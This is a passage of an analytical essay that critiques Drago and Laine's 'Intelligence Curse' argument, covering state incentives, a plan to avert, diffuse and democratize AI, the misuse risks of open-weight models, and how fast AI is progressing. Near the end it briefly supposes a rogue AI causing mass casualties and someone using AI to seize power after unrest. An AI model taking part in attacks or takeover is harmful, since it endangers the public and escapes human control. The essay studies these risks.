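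This is good evidence against relying on goodwill, but it does not test the incentive mechanism. The US government still depended on people's taxes in 2021, and on Drago's own theory it gains when children grow up to be productive workers. It therefore had a financial reason to keep the credit, but lacked the political will and let it lapse. If anything, this suggests that the incentive protects people less reliably than the theory implies. It also weakens the case for relying on elections, because the parents who lost the money could vote.

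### Rivalry between states

Drago and Laine apply their argument about competition to a basic income, saying that a state that taxed AI companies to pay for one "could fall behind other states". How far behind would depend on how much the spending slowed growth. Suppose two states start with economies of the same size. One economy doubles every year, while welfare spending slows the other's growth from 100% to 98%. After ten years the first economy is about 11% larger. If welfare spending slows growth to 80% instead, the first economy is nearly three times as large. The argument is therefore much stronger against an expensive welfare state than against the cheap help the optimists have in mind.

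Oman also suggests that sudden wealth can pay for both welfare and weapons. In 1975 Qaboos still spent 45% of his budget on defence and security, but oil income was growing so fast that he could build schools as well. Eibl and Hertog think this is why threatened rulers with oil can turn to welfare while poorer ones often cannot. But Oman had British and Iranian help and was not competing with a rival of equal strength.

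Drago and Laine also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history book which attributes every large reduction in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. They allow that AI might produce an exception, for instance if unemployed people had more time for politics. The history is a serious problem for Alexander's hope of eventual equality, but less of one for a basic income, which could keep people comfortable while leaving the largest fortunes intact.

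About a year after publishing his 2024 essay, Laine reviewed it and listed some questions he could not yet answer. One was how far competition between states explains why modern institutions treat people well, and in which AGI scenarios that explanation would still apply. The argument about rivalry depends on the answer. Another was what keeps a culture dynamic, and how that relates to material conditions and the distribution of power. He called Alexander's essay valuable for showing how many outcomes are possible, and said he had been meaning to write a response "for a long time".

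### A warning sign in state revenue

Drago and Laine's warning sign is a state's accounts coming to resemble an oil state's. The United States would start far from that point. Corporate taxes make up only 6.5% of its revenue, as Drago noted in January 2025, which is a little over half the OECD average. The Democratic Republic of Congo, by comparison, gets about a third of its revenue from mining.

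Corporate taxes come from every kind of company, so a useful version of the test would have to separate out the income from AI. Even then, it would flag countries that share the money, as Norway does, and could miss some that don't. A government too weak to tax AI companies would show no shift, however much its citizens had lost.

State spending per person would help to tell these cases apart. If spending on schools, health care and direct payments kept pace as revenue from AI rose, the country would be becoming more like Norway, but if it fell, the country would be becoming more like Equatorial Guinea.

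## Whether spreading AI widely would be too dangerous

Drago and Laine don't want ordinary people to depend on voters or rulers choosing to share AI wealth. Their main remedy is to spread AI itself, so that people still have something states and companies need. But capable AI would then also reach people who want to do harm.

### Avert, diffuse, democratize

*The Intelligence Curse* sets out a three-step plan. Its authors said on the Limitless Podcast in 2025 that they worked it out backwards, starting from Norway, whose democratic institutions handled the oil money well. But political power tends to follow economic power, so they concluded that democracy would be shaky unless people kept an economic role, for which they would need AI of their own. Widely available AI could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, so the plan's first step is to make the world safer.

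"Avert" therefore comes first, and means lowering the risk of catastrophe without central control. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes that DNA manufacturers screen their orders, cities monitor sewage for fast-growing pathogens, and ventilation systems kill germs with ultraviolet light. It also proposes using AI to rewrite old software and to prove mathematically that programs are secure. Its plan includes research on alignment (getting AIs to pursue the goals their creators give them) and on control (preventing even a misaligned AI from doing serious harm). No single defence has to be perfect, because each should catch some of what the others miss. It calls on governments to fund this work on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the development and rollout of Covid vaccines.

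In the first of the two stages of "Diffuse", companies would build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, such as Cursor, a programming tool that leaves a human in charge. People and small firms would own their local data and the specialised models trained on it. Price also matters, because an AI that does a skilled job for $20,000 a year is cheap for a company replacing an employee, but few individuals could afford one.

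Later, when AI does nearly everything better than people, each person would have agents trained on their own taste and judgement. The agents would work, the person would receive the income, and the state would tax it. In principle, the state would then still have a financial reason to care how its citizens were doing.

This later stage is the weakest part of the plan. Once an agent has learned somebody's judgement, that person may no longer be needed. One commenter on Drago's January essay found it "really hard" to think of any technology that would keep people economically relevant. Another suggested that such a technology would have to be an extension of the brain that could never function on its own. Drago and Laine admit that augmentation is not "an infinitely durable fix". They hope it will last long enough for many people to gain a stake in the AI economy, and they would ban AIs from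 owning assets or sitting on company boards.

*The Intelligence Curse* models the diffusion of AI on the personal computer, which took computing out of the hands of large organisations. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) makes a less hopeful comparison, to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s. Computers shrank in the 1970s, but AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres.

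"Democratize" means tying institutions more closely to the people they serve. AI could give politicians a detailed picture of what voters want, or audit confidential records without retaining their contents. "The Intelligence Curse" also calls for campaign finance reform and for faster courts and legislatures, since a president or prime minister using AI could otherwise act before anyone had time to object.

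### What a catastrophe would do to politics

Drago and Laine put defences first for political as well as humanitarian reasons. They think a disaster would allow centralising policies that are not feasible today. On the podcast they cited the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the US government quickly gained surveillance powers that have been hard to take back.

They don't expect every scare to have this effect. A malfunction or a small attack by somebody using AI would change little. A large attack from a rival country would make a government speed up its own AI programme. The dangerous cases are a mass-casualty attack by a person who clearly used AI, and a rogue AI that causes or attempts one.

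Smaller scares may matter more than this list implies. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported a push to limit how intelligent language models may become. Newton attributed the new urgency partly to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So far people have only called for limits. A cap that applied to everybody would not by itself give anyone a monopoly, although somebody would have to enforce it.

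### The case against release

Most people who raise the misuse objection are making a general point, not replying to Drago and Laine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a well-known version of it in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which considers what would happen if technology let ordinary people cause mass destruction. *AI and Cheap Weapons* raises a similar worry about AI. Only a few states have nuclear and biological weapons, partly because they are expensive and difficult to make, and AI could lower those barriers.

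Hardly anyone wants to kill large numbers of strangers, but if enough people have the means, even a tiny fraction of them is a danger. Suppose a billion people have a model that could help with such an attack, and one in ten million of them would try. That would be 100 attempts, and defences that stopped 99% of them would still let one through.

Attackers may also move faster than defenders. Hospitals and water companies have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that an attacker can skip it.

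Mistakes would also be permanent. Anyone can download and copy the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a company cannot withdraw it as it could a model running on its own servers. Gus Docker raised this objection with Drago in the September 2025 Future of Life Institute interview.

People disagree about how many would-be attackers AI could help. *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, a blog post about an official Danish threat assessment from 2026, reports that chatbots still make too many errors to be much use to people without training and laboratory experience. The greater concern in the assessment is people who are already competent. That makes the pool of attackers far smaller than a billion, at least for now. But the assessment covers today's chatbots, and Drago and Laine want to spread much more capable ones.

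In the transcript published by The Cognitive Revolution, Drago replied to Docker that researchers should make open models hard to misuse before anyone releases them. He cited work by Kyle O'Brien and others, who removed information about dangerous biology from a model's training data. This made the model partly resistant to later attempts to teach it that material. Ideally, a model would stop working if someone tried to retrain it this way.

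Docker asked what would happen with the next danger, and the one after that. Drago replied, "We are at the mercy of how fast we can rush our defenses." He compared the problem to pandemics, which people can prepare for but can't ban. Unlike the evolution of a virus, the release of a model is a company's choice, but Drago thinks powerful open models are coming anyway. He estimated that the Chinese ones were about six months behind the best closed models.

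Layered defences would help a great deal if they failed independently. In the example above, four layers that each stop 90% of attempts would reduce 100 attempts to an expected 0.01 successes. If an attempt that beats one layer usually beats the rest, the expected number is closer to ten. An attacker who can study a downloaded model in private has plenty of time to look for a weakness the layers share.

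### The dangers of central control

Drago and Laine also reply that the alternative, central control of AI, is dangerous. The campaign group PauseAI proposes a global authority that could decide when anyone may train a model with more than a billion parameters. GPT-2, a model from 2019, was larger than that. PauseAI concedes that centralisation could create "a single point of failure". Bostrom's paper describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. Drago and Laine compare such schemes to Lenin's dictatorship, which was supposed to wither away but instead gave Stalin his power.

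Bostrom's scheme is for a world in which ordinary people can cause mass catastrophes, so the choice there would be between two terrible outcomes. PauseAI's proposal is also less like a monopoly than the comparison suggests. Drago said in the interview that having sole control of an aligned superintelligence makes a person "a de facto dictator unless they choose not to be". He did not think a policy of nobody building it carries the same danger, though he doubted that it was workable. An authority that blocked all large training runs would have a worrying amount of power, but it would not have a superintelligence unless it later let somebody build one.

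Some writers reject the choice between openness and control. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez call for taking safety seriously while keeping innovation decentralised. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) agrees with Drago and Laine that safety arguments are leaving a handful of companies in charge of the most advanced work. But Konwinski does not want "openness at all costs" and proposes a well-funded research commons.

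Drago and Laine are closer to this middle ground than their attack on centralisation suggests. On the podcast they were "broadly pretty supportive" of open source, especially once society has protected itself against the worst disasters. They also favour restricting totalitarian states' access to AI.

Developers, however, are not waiting for the defences. In July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter organised by Microsoft in support of open-weight models (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The letter argued that closed models can also be breached or misused. This is true, but a company can cut off a user who misuses its closed model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Drago and Laine still have a commercial interest in diffusion, since their employer,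 Thinking Machines, calls for AIs "as diverse and distributed as people themselves are" in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*.

### Whether defences are keeping pace

Computer security will probably be the first test of whether spreading AI widely is too dangerous. Drago and Laine think AI may make it cheaper for defenders to search their own software for flaws, but attackers can use it to search too. Once a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that was missed.

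In April 2025 the authors wrote that proving software secure still took a lot of custom mathematical work, though AI might make it practical on a large scale. If open-weight models gain dangerous hacking abilities within a year, as Astral Codex Ten says the industry expects, there will be little time to do this for the world's old software.

Drago and Laine thought the greatest risk lay in old code run by organisations without much technical skill, which are likely to be the last to benefit. The problem is harder for biological defences, because people have to fit the lamps, test the sewage and approve the vaccines. Drago and Laine say biological defence is the part that private companies are least able to solve alone. Screening DNA orders was still voluntary when they wrote.

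### Whether there is enough time

In April 2025, Drago and Laine expected people to remain useful alongside AI for "at least a few years". They relied partly on METR, a research organisation that measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. On the trend at that point, it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability, and almost nine years before it could complete year-long ones. They expected AI to take longer to master vaguer work that depends on context.

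Those figures imply that task length doubles about every seven months. They also imply that in December 2026, month-long tasks were still a little over five years away, or about nine doublings. Halving a working month of 170 hours nine times gives 20 minutes, so models should have been finishing tasks of about that length. In fact, the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The comparison is rough because "often" may mean less than 80% of the time, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

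The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* (2025) in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. Drago and Laine had found some hope in the argument that AI research might be harder to automate than ordinary work, which would encourage labs to spend their computing power on serving customers. *AI 2027* assumes the opposite, since its rapid progress depends on automated research.

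If progress is close to that fast, the period in which AI mainly complements people could end less than three years after the authors described it. They wanted people to use that time to build businesses and acquire assets, and they wanted politics to catch up. They warned of a society that recognizes full automation and goes through it within one election cycle, and compared this to Russia's rapid economic transition in the 1990s, when a few oligarchs seized most of the gains.

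Drago and Laine think developers can lengthen the period by building tools that leave decisions to people. But they concede that fully autonomous agents may be most competitive in the long run, so a company that keeps people involved could lose to one that doesn't.

### Whether other dangers come first

Some critics think the problem will arrive too late to matter. A commenter on Drago's January essay expected AI to kill everyone within a few years of becoming better and cheaper than people at most work, and saw little point in worrying about jobs before then. Laine's point about preparing for the futures in which people survive applies here too. He also said that the arguments for alignment and hardening require only a risk of catastrophe, not of extinction. This is a fair defence of working on the problem, but it does not show how much AI safety effort the problem deserves.

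Platformer made a related objection to a manifesto by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saying it redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power instead of whether people can control the systems they build. The objection applies less to Drago and Laine, who make control part of their first step.

Their first step may nevertheless work against their goal. If alignment means that AIs obey their owners, success would give powerful actors the obedient workforce that the authors fear. A commenter told Drago that his argument seemed to count against this kind of alignment, and suggested giving AI good values instead. Drago replied that companies would build obedient systems by default, because an AI that refused to help concentrate power would be hard to sell. The joint series proposes aligning AIs to individual users to avoid this problem, but that would protect people only if their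 AIs could compete with those of large companies and states.

The commenter who worried more about AI-assisted coups, propaganda and lobbying than about lost economic power also thought these threats might need quite different policies. Laine replied that economic decline makes coups easier, and Drago described in the interview how this might happen. In his scenario, a government introduces a basic income that is too small, unrest grows, and a few very powerful companies tire of the government's demands. Somebody with AI then has a good opportunity to take over.

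The commenter was not persuaded, replying that rapid AI progress would strengthen coups and propaganda at least as much as it would strengthen economic pressures. A group with a large enough lead in AI might seize power while most people still had jobs. Spreading AI widely could help prevent that by shrinking the lead, so the authors' remedy does not depend on economic decline coming first. The plan has a bigger gap on propaganda, which Laine conceded the series covers only in passing. Cheap, widely available AI would help propagandists as well as the people they target.
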